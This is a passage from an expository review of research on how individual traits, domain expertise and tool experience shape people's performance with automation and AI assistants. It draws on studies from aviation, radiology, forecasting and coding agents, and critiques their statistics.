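Attentional control is the ability to focus on one thing and shift to another when necessary. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, correlated at about 0.4 with both monitoring and multitasking, but Brady and colleagues found no studies relating it to performance with automation.

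The personality figures are much less certain than they look in the table. The 95% interval for conscientiousness runs from 0.08 to 0.42, so the more conscientious of two people might do better between 53% and 64% of the time. For extraversion the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.36, which is too wide to be useful to an employer. Many of the experiments also measured personality with very short questionnaires, some with only ten questions for five traits. Brady and colleagues point out that such unreliable measures make real relationships look weaker than they are.

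Conscientious people, who tend to be careful and persistent, did better at monitoring but slightly worse in every multitasking study in the meta-analysis. Brady and colleagues suspect that conscientious people dwell on details and keep tasks they should hand over. They cite an experiment by Lin in which conscientious participants relied less on the automation when the workload was high, were less accurate and missed more tasks. If their explanation is right, conscientiousness could help a night-shift plant operator but hinder someone supervising six drones.

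The reported correlation between boredom proneness and performance, +0.31, looks wrong. It would mean that easily bored people performed better, but Brady and colleagues explain it by the difficulty such people have in staying attentive, which would produce a negative correlation. The positive sign may come from the way some studies scored the questionnaire, so the result is not a good reason to recruit operators who are easily bored.

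A larger problem is that these correlations don't isolate skill with automation. General mental ability predicts performance in many kinds of jobs, with correlations of 0.40 or higher after statistical corrections, and working memory is closely related to it. Someone with a good working memory would probably also fly the simulator better by hand.

### How working memory and attention could help

*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* measured how quickly 85 people monitoring automated aircraft functions reacted to failures. For some of them, a second failure followed the first. They reacted late to the second failure, as people tend to do because they are still occupied with the first. This delay is known as cognitive lock-up. Participants with better working memory and sustained attention reacted slightly faster to the first failure, and their advantage was larger for the second.

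This fits what working memory does. An operator dealing with a failed fuel pump has to remember what she has already tried while noticing that the cabin pressure is falling. Before the first failure she has little to remember, so a good memory helps her little. A test with a single failure would therefore not show most of the benefit, and real emergencies often involve more than one fault.

The abilities that matter can also depend on what the automation does. *Expertise Development With Different Types of Automation* followed 61 beginners through 16 trials of simulated air traffic control with information automation, which supplies extra information, and decision automation, which takes over part of the choice. With information automation alone, demand on working memory rose in later trials, when learners had extra feedback to remember. Decision automation placed greater demands on their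 ability to process information, but only at the start. The proposed reason is that a suggested decision prompts learners to work out why it makes sense. A test that identifies the fastest beginners might therefore select different people from one that predicts who will be best after 16 trials.

Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, distinguished performing well from checking the automation well. In the study, 40 students and 42 adults aged about 65 to 75 looked for the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a map. An automated table gave the distances but was wrong in a fifth of the trials, and participants could check it against the map. Leidheiser measured working memory by having them solve sums while remembering a series of letters.

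Among the older adults, working memory explained 18% of the differences in accuracy when the table listed every pair of units. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, the same as in the meta-analysis. When the table showed only the three best pairs, working memory explained 11%. Working memory did not predict accuracy among the students, who had higher scores to begin with.

Leidheiser then measured each person's dependence on the table as the difference between their results when the table was right and when it was wrong. Working memory did not predict this dependence, explaining only about 1% of the differences once age was taken into account. People with better working memory did better at the task, at least among the older adults, but there was no sign that they were better at catching the table's mistakes. One experiment of this size can't rule out a modest effect, and lock-up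 strains memory more than a single wrong table does. Still, this result is a reason to doubt that the 0.43 in the meta-analysis measures resistance to complacency.

### Can a questionnaire identify complacent people?

The Complacency Potential Rating Scale is the best-known questionnaire for measuring how prone people are to complacency with automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of complacency research (Gawron, 2019), reports that the scale's developers tried it on 139 undergraduates and then on another 175. People rate their agreement with 20 statements, such as one that cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. Most people would now agree with that statement whether or not they check an autopilot, so it probably does little to identify complacent operators.

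*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) compared scores on the complacency scale with behaviour. Twenty-four non-pilots steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while automation monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. Among people with high complacency scores, the score had a correlation of −0.42 with the share of these failures they detected. This estimate is imprecise. If the high scorers were half the sample, the 95% interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.20. Singh described the relationship as modest. Extraversion did not predict detection.

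Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, reports a NASA experiment in which 40 undergraduates did similar tasks. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a measure of complacency were worse than low scorers at telling failures from normal operation, but the two groups did about equally well when reliability varied. A measure of complacency should show this pattern, since steady automation gives people the most reason to relax.

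But the high scorers in this experiment also made steering errors nearly twice as large, and complacency about automation cannot explain that because they steered by hand. Scores on the scale also correlated strongly with questionnaire measures of boredom proneness (0.60) and everyday absent-mindedness (0.71). The scale may have identified people who were inattentive in general, or who did not care much about the experiment.

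In Leidheiser's experiment, older adults scored higher on the complacency scale than students, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they depended on the faulty aid. Age explained about 16% of the variation in complacency scores and 1% of the variation in behaviour. The older adults had twice as long for each trial, which may have helped them check. Even so, an employer who screened these people with the scale would have rejected more of the older ones for no benefit.

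High scorers on the scale missed more failures in two small experiments, so it measures somewhat more than attitudes. The evidence is far too thin to predict whether a particular applicant will miss failures. Newer questionnaires include questions about monitoring itself, such as whether watching automation is a waste of time. This seems a better approach, although people who say they would check an autopilot often may not keep checking it.

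### Trust and other dispositions

People also differ in how much they trust automation before they know anything about a particular system. Some expect it to be almost perfect. Others think in all-or-nothing terms and consider a system broken if it makes one mistake. Researchers call these two beliefs together the perfect automation schema. In the studies that Brady and colleagues pooled, all from the same research group, high expectations were associated with greater trust, while all-or-nothing thinking had almost no relationship with it. Brady and colleagues also describe a study in which all-or-nothing thinkers began with more trust and lost it faster after errors, a pattern that a single average would hide.

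Trust is an attitude, though, and does little to predict who will catch a wrong output. Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024), in *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, studied behaviour directly. Fifty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an imperfect aid told them whether a set of photographs contained a threat. They had to switch away from the circle to check the aid. The researchers measured 28 traits, including the perfect automation schema, and five kinds of behaviour, such as accepting the aid's silence without looking at the photographs.

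Hidalgo and colleagues report four statistically significant links, all with accepting silence unchecked. None involved the perfect automation schema. People who liked taking risks accepted silence unchecked less often, and people who described themselves as rational decision-makers did so more often. Both results are unexpected. With 28 traits and five behaviours there are 140 possible correlations, and about seven of them would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. Hidalgo and colleagues call the work exploratory and ask for larger samples. Until those exist, the four links are best treated as noise.

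### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Different traits may matter for people who use AI assistants, since most of them are not monitoring gauges. In Ming's pilot, teams of three forecast real events in economics, business and international relations that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams had no AI, and fourteen could consult one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. Each person entered their own forecasts, so the analysis covered 35 people without AI and 42 with it.

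Ming scored the forecasts by their squared error, multiplied by 100. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores 4, and someone who always answers 50% scores 25. Lower scores are better, so a trait that predicts accuracy has a negative correlation with the score.

| Trait | Correlation with error, without AI | Correlation with error, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | about −0.45 | −0.10 |
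| Fluid reasoning | about −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Perspective-taking | about −0.45 | −0.32 |
| Curiosity | about −0.45 | −0.26 |
| Intellectual humility | −0.66 | −0.25 |

Ming concludes that raw ability matters less with AI because AI supplies a minimum level of performance. In Ming's view, perspective-taking, curiosity and intellectual humility determine who performs above that minimum. But among the people who had AI, only perspective-taking had a statistically significant correlation with performance.

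The sample is too small to support the contrast. With 42 people, the 95% intervals are −0.39 to 0.21 for general ability and −0.57 to −0.02 for perspective-taking, so ability could easily matter as much as perspective-taking. Even for ability, where the correlation went from −0.45 to −0.10, a drop this large would occur by chance about one time in nine if AI made no difference. These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because they treat teammates who discussed the questions as independent.

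Every trait in the table also predicted error less well with AI than without it, and the drop was larger for humility than for ability. Perspective-taking, curiosity and humility may be traits of good forecasters in general, whether or not they use a chatbot.

Error also varied with how people used the AI. Twenty-four people mostly adopted the model's answer and had an average error of 10.4. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made and averaged 31.7, worse than always answering 50%. Another nine reasoned back and forth with the model and averaged 3.8, better than any of the four models alone. These nine scored much higher than the other AI users on humility, curiosity and perspective-taking. But they also scored about one and a half standard deviations higher on general ability and fluid reasoning, a very large difference. This pattern doesn't show in the overall correlations because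 the errors of the people who checked a guess were so large and scattered that they account for most of the variation.

The two kinds of work probably also draw on different abilities. A control room operator has to remember readings that have left the screen while the process keeps running. Working memory should matter less to someone using an assistant, who can scroll up, reread the answer and take ten minutes to think. Perspective-taking and theory of mind should help a user explain things to an assistant, but they are unlikely to help an operator notice a stuck gauge.

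Sample size better explains the missing effect of ability than the difference between the tasks does. In Riedl and Weidmann's much larger sample, the people who did best alone also did best with AI. The difference between the tasks more plausibly explains why perspective-taking might matter with an assistant. A fair test would be to have the same people monitor a simulated plant and work with an assistant, and see whether working memory predicts performance better on the first task than on the second. Somebody supervising several coding agents at once may be more like the plant operator than the forecaster.

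### What selection tests can do

*Personnel selection influences on remotely piloted aircraft human-system integration* (Carretta and King, 2015) divides selection into two stages. The first picks candidates with the aptitude to benefit from training, and the second excludes people on medical grounds. Tests of working memory and spatial ability belong in the first stage, where they could be useful if many people apply for a few jobs.

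Working memory correlates with performance at 0.43. If an employer hires the half of its applicants who score highest on working memory, about 64% of them will perform better than the typical applicant, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random. If it hires only the top tenth, the share rises to about 79%. This improvement is well worth the price of a test for an air force that spends a great deal on training each operator. But the test's errors hurt applicants, because when the employer hires the top half, 36% of those it rejects would also have performed better than the typical applicant.

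In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because armed forces already test applicants' reasoning and a working-memory test would partly measure the same thing. The 0.43 is also for overall performance, so the people hired might be quicker and more accurate without being any better at noticing when the automation is wrong.

Other tests are less useful for selecting operators. Personality questionnaires predict little, and conscientiousness might be an advantage for an applicant in one job but a disadvantage in another. Complacency scales are also easy to fake in hiring, since any applicant can guess that a safe operator claims to check everything. Time spent on video games had a correlation of 0.30 with performance, but Brady and colleagues could not explain the correlation, and they are sceptical of the popular idea that playing games improves cognitive ability. For AI assistants,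 given Ming's correlation of −0.32, using a perspective-taking questionnaire to choose between two users would identify the better one about 60% of the time, with an interval of 51% to 69%.

Brady and colleagues suggest trying tests that resemble the job, in which applicants monitor displays or do several tasks at once. These should predict performance better than a questionnaire because they make the same demands as the work, but little research had linked them to performance with automation. To identify people who catch errors, such a test would also need many planted failures, because one or two are too few to rank applicants.

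Employers can also use what they know about people's abilities without rejecting anyone. Szalma (2009), in *Individual differences in human-technology interaction*, argues that designers should study differences between operators as closely as they study displays and controls. An operator with a weaker working memory might do well with a display that keeps unresolved faults on the screen, or with extra practice at handling two failures in a row. The design of an assistant may also change how people use it. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a model that asked questions and withheld answers, and 30% of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of people given ordinary models. The groups were too small to be sure of the difference, and users of the model that asked questions rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10.

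## Knowledge of the task and time spent with the tool

Employers can do little about an operator's working memory, but operators gain experience every week, both with the work and with the tool. An operator can have much of one kind and little of the other, like a radiologist who has read mammograms for twenty years but has never used an AI aid. Years of work build task knowledge. Time with a tool might build skill with automation, although people can use a tool for years without learning where it fails. Many common measures of experience, such as a pilot's flight hours, mix the two kinds of experience.

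### Experienced readers and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the experiment with the fictitious AI product, compared radiologists at three levels of experience.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
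| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference when the tool's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got most of the mammograms wrong. The moderately experienced did only slightly better than the inexperienced. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of mistake that sends healthy women for biopsies.

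The experiment can't show why the veterans did better. Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without AI. The veterans may have been more sceptical of the aid, or equally trusting but better at reading mammograms, so that a wrong suggestion more often conflicted with what they could see.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later experiment that did include reading without AI. Ten readers went through a set of mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial aid. Among the cancers that the aid missed, the median reader caught 71% alone and 39% with the aid, so readers were making omission errors on cancers that many of them could find unaided. On healthy mammograms that the aid wrongly flagged, however, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% alone.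 An aid's misses can therefore do a lot of harm even when its false alarms do none. The article gives no breakdown by experience, so this experiment doesn't settle what protected Dratsch's veterans.

### Residents who held up better than veterans

The 2026 breast-imaging study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much stronger effect of training. Twenty radiology residents each read 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the chance of cancer. For each case, half the residents saw a correct estimate and half saw an incorrect one. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

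When the AI's estimates were wrong, the share of cases in which junior residents recommended the correct management fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. Among advanced residents, the share barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%, although the 95% interval allows for a fall of up to 11 points. The difference was largest for cancers that the AI rated low-risk. Junior residents managed 92% of the cancers correctly with a right estimate and 48% with a wrong one, while advanced residents managed 88% and 96%.

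Fourth-year residents probably don't resist wrong advice better than radiologists with 15 years of practice, and the tasks were very different. Dratsch's radiologists had to find and grade something in an image, and the boundaries between BI-RADS categories are not sharp. The residents read a text that already described the findings, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Anyone who had learned which findings suggest cancer could see that such an estimate made no sense. The residents also filled in an online form unsupervised and had no time limit.

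Advanced residents noticed the wrong estimates and gave them a median confidence of 1 out of 5, while junior residents gave them 3. The juniors had less to compare the estimates with. Even when the AI was right, they put only 44% of cancers in the correct BI-RADS group. This suggests that the advanced residents' resistance came mostly from knowing breast imaging, since nothing in the study gave them more practice with AI.

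### Does experience predict who benefits?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with a much larger sample. They analysed the work of 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. For each X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions on a scale from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues measured the gain from AI as

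gain = error without AI − error with AI

where the error is the distance between the radiologist's estimate and the true probability. A radiologist who says 30 when the right answer is 50 has an error of 20. If she says 40 with the AI's help, she has gained 10.

Radiologists differed considerably in how much they gained from AI, and some did worse with it. The half that benefited more gained 0.47 points on average, while the other half lost 0.36. Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict who would benefit more, but the predictions were of little practical use. The half predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the other half gained 0.09.

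The radiologists' performance without AI didn't reliably predict how much they gained from using it either, but those who performed better without AI generally also performed better with it.

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dratsch's experiment and the residents' study measured accuracy when the AI was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the average gain over all cases, and their AI was usually close to the truth. An experienced radiologist could be much better at rejecting bad advice and still show an ordinary average gain if bad advice is rare. Large AI errors did mislead Yu's radiologists, whose own error grew by nearly 17 points on average when the AI's estimate was off by more than 80 points.

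Yu's result counts against the common assumption that years of practice show who should work with an aid, at least for chest X-rays. So does the small difference between Dratsch's beginners and moderately experienced radiologists. A hospital would learn more by testing its radiologists with the actual aid on cases with known answers, as Yu and colleagues also recommend.

### Domain expertise with a coding agent

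A radiologist's aid assesses a case that somebody else has chosen, but users have to tell a coding agent what to build, which gives their knowledge another way to affect the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it.

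Anthropic had a Claude model read each transcript and rate the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never programmed would count as an expert if she told the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and caught the case it got wrong.

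| Outcome | Novice | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

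A verified success required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. "Trouble" means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and took into account whether the user worked in software.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so people with a working knowledge of the subject did nearly as well as experts. Knowing how to program mattered less than one might expect. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for those in other occupations.

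The recovery figures may understate experts' advantage, because experts ran into trouble less often and on harder problems. The estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the scale to the top. Even after Anthropic's adjustments, the figures therefore compare a novice who got stuck on a routine script with an expert who got stuck on something difficult.

A more serious problem is that Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings are not independent and the advantage looks larger than it is. The signs of expertise included how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. When a session goes badly, the user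 may look confused only because of the agent's mistakes.

On the looser measure, which depends less on hard evidence in the transcript, the gap is 14 or 15 points, still large enough to matter. Sessions went better when users knew what they wanted and checked whether they had got it. But giving precise directions and asking for checks are also part of skill with automation. Anthropic's expertise rating combines this skill with task knowledge, so its results can't show how much each contributes.

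### Do people get better by using the tool?

In its *Learning curves* report, Anthropic (2026) also used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with all other users. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

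Learning by doing is the obvious explanation. People who have used Claude for months may have learned how much background to give it, which tasks to avoid and when to ask for another attempt. Their habits fit this explanation, since they were more likely to refine work over several rounds and less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction.

But the longer-standing users were also a different group of people. Those who sign up early for a new technology are often programmers or enthusiasts, who may have been good at it from the first day. Comparing people on the same task removes some of this cohort effect, and the fall from 5 points to 3 suggests that differences in tasks accounted for a good part of the raw gap. People doing the same task can still differ, though. Two users may both ask for help with a company's finances when one is an experienced analyst and the other is trying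 to understand a balance sheet for the first time.

Survivorship could produce the rest without anyone learning anything. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 40%, and neither half ever improves. New users as a group succeed 50% of the time. If 70% of the stronger users are still there after six months, but only 30% of the weaker ones, the group that remains succeeds 54% of the time:

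0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

That 4-point gap is as large as the one Anthropic found with full controls. The retention rates are invented, but it is plausible that people who get poor results stop using a product. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and presents learning by doing as one possible explanation.

Following the same accounts from their first week would give better evidence. If people learn, their success should rise relative to that of newcomers using the same model in the same week. The comparison with newcomers is necessary because Claude also changes. If survivorship is the cause, people who later leave should be less successful from the start than those who stay. The number of conversations would also measure practice better than the age of an account, because someone who signed up a year ago may have used Claude only twice.

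The evidence that use makes people better is still weak. Months of practice probably teach people something, but 4 points isn't a reliable estimate of how much. Yu and colleagues' finding that radiologists with experience of AI tools gained no more than others is another reason for caution.

### A little knowledge of AI

Experience with AI might also change how readily people accept its advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

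Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. They estimated that people changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They suggest that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

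The fall at the top is less certain than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a curve with a squared term, so it had to bend somewhere, and their published coefficients give 16% only for an index of 1. Nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where the same equation gives about 19%. Few people scored near 0.9, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31, which is left of the curve's peak. The rise from low to middling background therefore rests on much more data than the fall that follows it.

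Horowitz and Kahn's main measure also combines switches to correct advice with switches to wrong advice, so it does not isolate automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so on average they had little to lose by taking advice.

A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured the more important outcome, how often people switched to a wrong answer after the AI contradicted their first one. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these cases and the public in 9.0%. Among only the cases where the AI was wrong, the adjusted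 rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The cadets knew more about AI, but this does not seem to be why they did better. When Kahn and colleagues included AI background in their statistical model, it did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, while being a cadet still did. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training helped, including training in making decisions with AI. They can't prove it, because the cadets also differed from the public in that they all attended one American academy and took the survey in 2025, three years after the others.

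The cadets' resistance to bad advice did not make them better than the public at accepting good advice. They stuck with a wrong first answer despite correct AI advice in 44.4% of cases, compared with 45.1% for the public.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

The best-known evidence that novices gain most comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 support workers as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies in customer chats. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

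Anthropic's data on coding agents seem to show the reverse because they cover how often sessions succeeded, but not how the same people would have done without the agent. An expert programmer could have finished many of those tasks alone, so much of the expert's success is not a gain from AI. A novice who could not have written any of the program gains a great deal from even a partial success. Experts can therefore have the best results with AI while novices improve the most, as Riedl and Weidmann found for reasoning questions.

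Both patterns also appear in medicine. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a study of radiologists working with an AI assistant, the least experienced showed the largest increase in correct diagnoses, although the overall gain was not statistically significant. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using AI, after adjusting for the type of scan.

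Bad luck in the unaided test can inflate the gains reported for novices through regression to the mean, as it can with before-and-after scores on reasoning questions. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with their own data. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more when the researchers measured skill and gain on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used different cases for each. Any study that sorts people by their unaided score and then subtracts that score from their aided one is open to this error.

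Even without that error, novices can be the people whom an aid misleads most and also the people who gain most from it. If p is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the average gain in accuracy is

gain = (1 − p) × accuracy with right advice + p × accuracy with wrong advice − accuracy alone

Dratsch's experiment gives two of these accuracies, but not how accurate the radiologists were without the aid. Suppose that inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly alone and very experienced ones 75%. With an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, the inexperienced would reach 76.7%, a gain of about 17 points, and the very experienced would reach 80.5%, a gain of about 5. The aid would help the inexperienced as long as it was wrong less than about 33% of the time, but it would start to harm the very experienced at about 20%, because they have less to gain from good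 advice.

This calculation assumes that right and wrong suggestions fall on equally difficult cases. In practice, Yu and colleagues found no such advantage for weaker readers. Radiologists in their study changed their readings much less in response to the AI than those in Dratsch's study did, which limits how much more one group could gain than another. The calculation also leaves out how harmful each mistake is. A hospital might reject an aid that raises its junior readers' average accuracy if the mistakes it adds are missed cancers.

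### Experienced developers

Experts sometimes gain nothing. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The trial covered 246 tasks in projects the developers had worked on for five years on average, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

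In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. They had excellent knowledge of the tasks but could not tell whether the tool was helping them.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI than without it, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a 95% interval from 15% less to 9% more.

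These results do not establish that the returning developers had learned to use AI, because the tools had also improved and ten people are too few to show a real difference from the recruits. The returning developers were also the ones still willing to do half of their tasks without AI. METR (2026) reports that many developers were no longer willing to do this, and that 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The researchers think the true speed-up is probably larger than their estimates, but they consider their data only very weak evidence of its size.

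The developers seem to have had some knowledge of which tasks to give an agent, which is part of setting it up well, even if they misjudged the size of the benefit. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% for tasks that developers had expected to be much quicker with AI.

METR's latest experiment, a pilot called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone a model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot has no group without AI, so it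 does not update the figure of 19%. It does show that tenure is hard to interpret, because a change of model can make a far larger difference than the few points that separate Anthropic's longer-term and newer users.

### Advice that contains expertise, and agents that need it

The type of help probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. The customer-support assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best workers. Its suggested replies gave beginners some of those workers' knowledge, and a beginner only had to recognise a sensible answer and send it. The best workers received advice that resembled what they already did.

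A coding agent also has a great deal of expertise, but mostly in how to write programs. Somebody has to tell it which bookkeeping rules a company follows. The developers METR studied in early 2025 had a stronger form of this problem, because the AI had far less information about their projects than they did. The result depends more on the user when the task requires more knowledge that only the user has.

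Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. Each instruction led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Experts could give Claude more to do at once, presumably because they could specify a larger piece of work and tell whether the result was right.

The same product often provides both kinds of help. A junior accountant who asks an assistant how companies usually treat a lease is getting advice based on expert practice. If she then tells it to rebuild her company's lease records, she has to direct the work and notice if it has applied the usual rule to a contract with unusual terms. She may gain more than a senior colleague would from the first request but get a worse result from the second.

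If agents come to need less direction, the advantage of expertise should shrink. Anthropic says this is worth watching for because it would suggest that models were starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success about five points more often than everyone else, and this related gap stayed the same over the seven months even as both groups improved.

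## Why the same skill looks different across workplaces

Five years with an automated system can teach an operator much more in some jobs than in others, because operators in some jobs are more likely to find out about errors. A programmer usually finds out within minutes that an agent's code doesn't run, but a radiologist may never learn that she and her software aid both missed a tumour. Operators can also use more of their skill in some jobs than in others. A driver who knows exactly where her car's automation fails may still have only two seconds to correct an error.

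The table compares typical conditions in five workplaces. In partly automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

| | Airline flying | Partly automated driving | Radiology | Process control | Office use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system fails | Rarely | Often, mostly in small ways | On a steady share of images | Rarely | Rarely on easy tasks, often on hard ones |
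| Whether errors come to light | Usually, and investigators study the serious ones | At once, if the driver is looking | Months later or never | Usually, though a slow fault can stay hidden | At once for code that crashes, perhaps never for a wrong figure |
| Time to act | Seconds to minutes | Seconds or less | Minutes | Seconds to hours | Usually as long as the user wants |
| Competing tasks | Radio, navigation and checklists, shared by two pilots | Phone, passengers, other traffic | A queue of further images | Several alarms at once | Deadlines and other work |
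| Selection and licensing | Strict, with repeated tests on the aircraft type | An ordinary driving licence | Years of medical training, rarely a test with the aid | Company training, with state licences at nuclear plants | Usually none for the AI |
| Who is responsible | The captain and the airline | The driver | The radiologist and the hospital | The operator and the company | The user or the employer, often without a clear rule |

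### What experience can teach

Operators can only learn from the failures they find out about:

failures the operator learns of = outputs × share that are wrong × share of errors that come to light

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 images a year with an aid that is wrong on 10% of them, which makes 500 errors. If she catches half of these herself and the hospital later discovers a tenth of the rest, she learns of 275, so the aid appears to be wrong 5.5% of the time. A colleague who catches only a fifth of the errors learns of 140, and to him the same aid appears to be wrong 2.8% of the time. The weaker reader therefore sees more reason to trust the aid. (This leaves out the correct outputs that each of them mistakes for errors.)

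A person's ability to judge the same assistant can also vary by task. An office worker who uses it for spreadsheets and summaries may know roughly how often its formulas fail, because a broken formula shows an error message, but have no idea how often its summaries omit something important.

A pilot experiences few serious failures in a career but can also learn from other crews' failures, because investigators publish accident reports and airlines build training around past failures. Few offices have anything similar. If an AI assistant invents a figure for one employee, coworkers probably won't hear about it.

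Drivers meet failures far more often. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) cites road tests of five partly automated systems by the motoring organisation AAA in 2022. An adverse event, such as leaving the lane or failing to slow down, occurred about once every 8 miles, or every eight minutes at 60 miles an hour. The tests also found that drivers tended to become more distracted with the system on, although such frequent reminders ought to keep them alert. Perhaps drivers learn that failures are easy to fix, since a touch on the steering wheel corrects most of them. That would prepare them badly for the rare failure that is hard to fix.

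The time an operator has to respond determines which parts of the skill matter. In the simulator experiment *Highly automated driving*, drivers had eight seconds to respond when the car asked them to take over. A car on a motorway at 110 km/h travels about 245 metres in that time. Drivers of the partly automated cars that AAA tested have a harder task, because they have to notice for themselves that something is wrong. Someone with excellent judgement but slow reactions could therefore use an office assistant well but supervise a car poorly.

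Competing tasks can also hide skill. The lung radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed needed considerable time to reconcile the aid's results with their own. A radiologist who looks careful on a quiet morning could look complacent on an overloaded night shift, even though she knows just as much.

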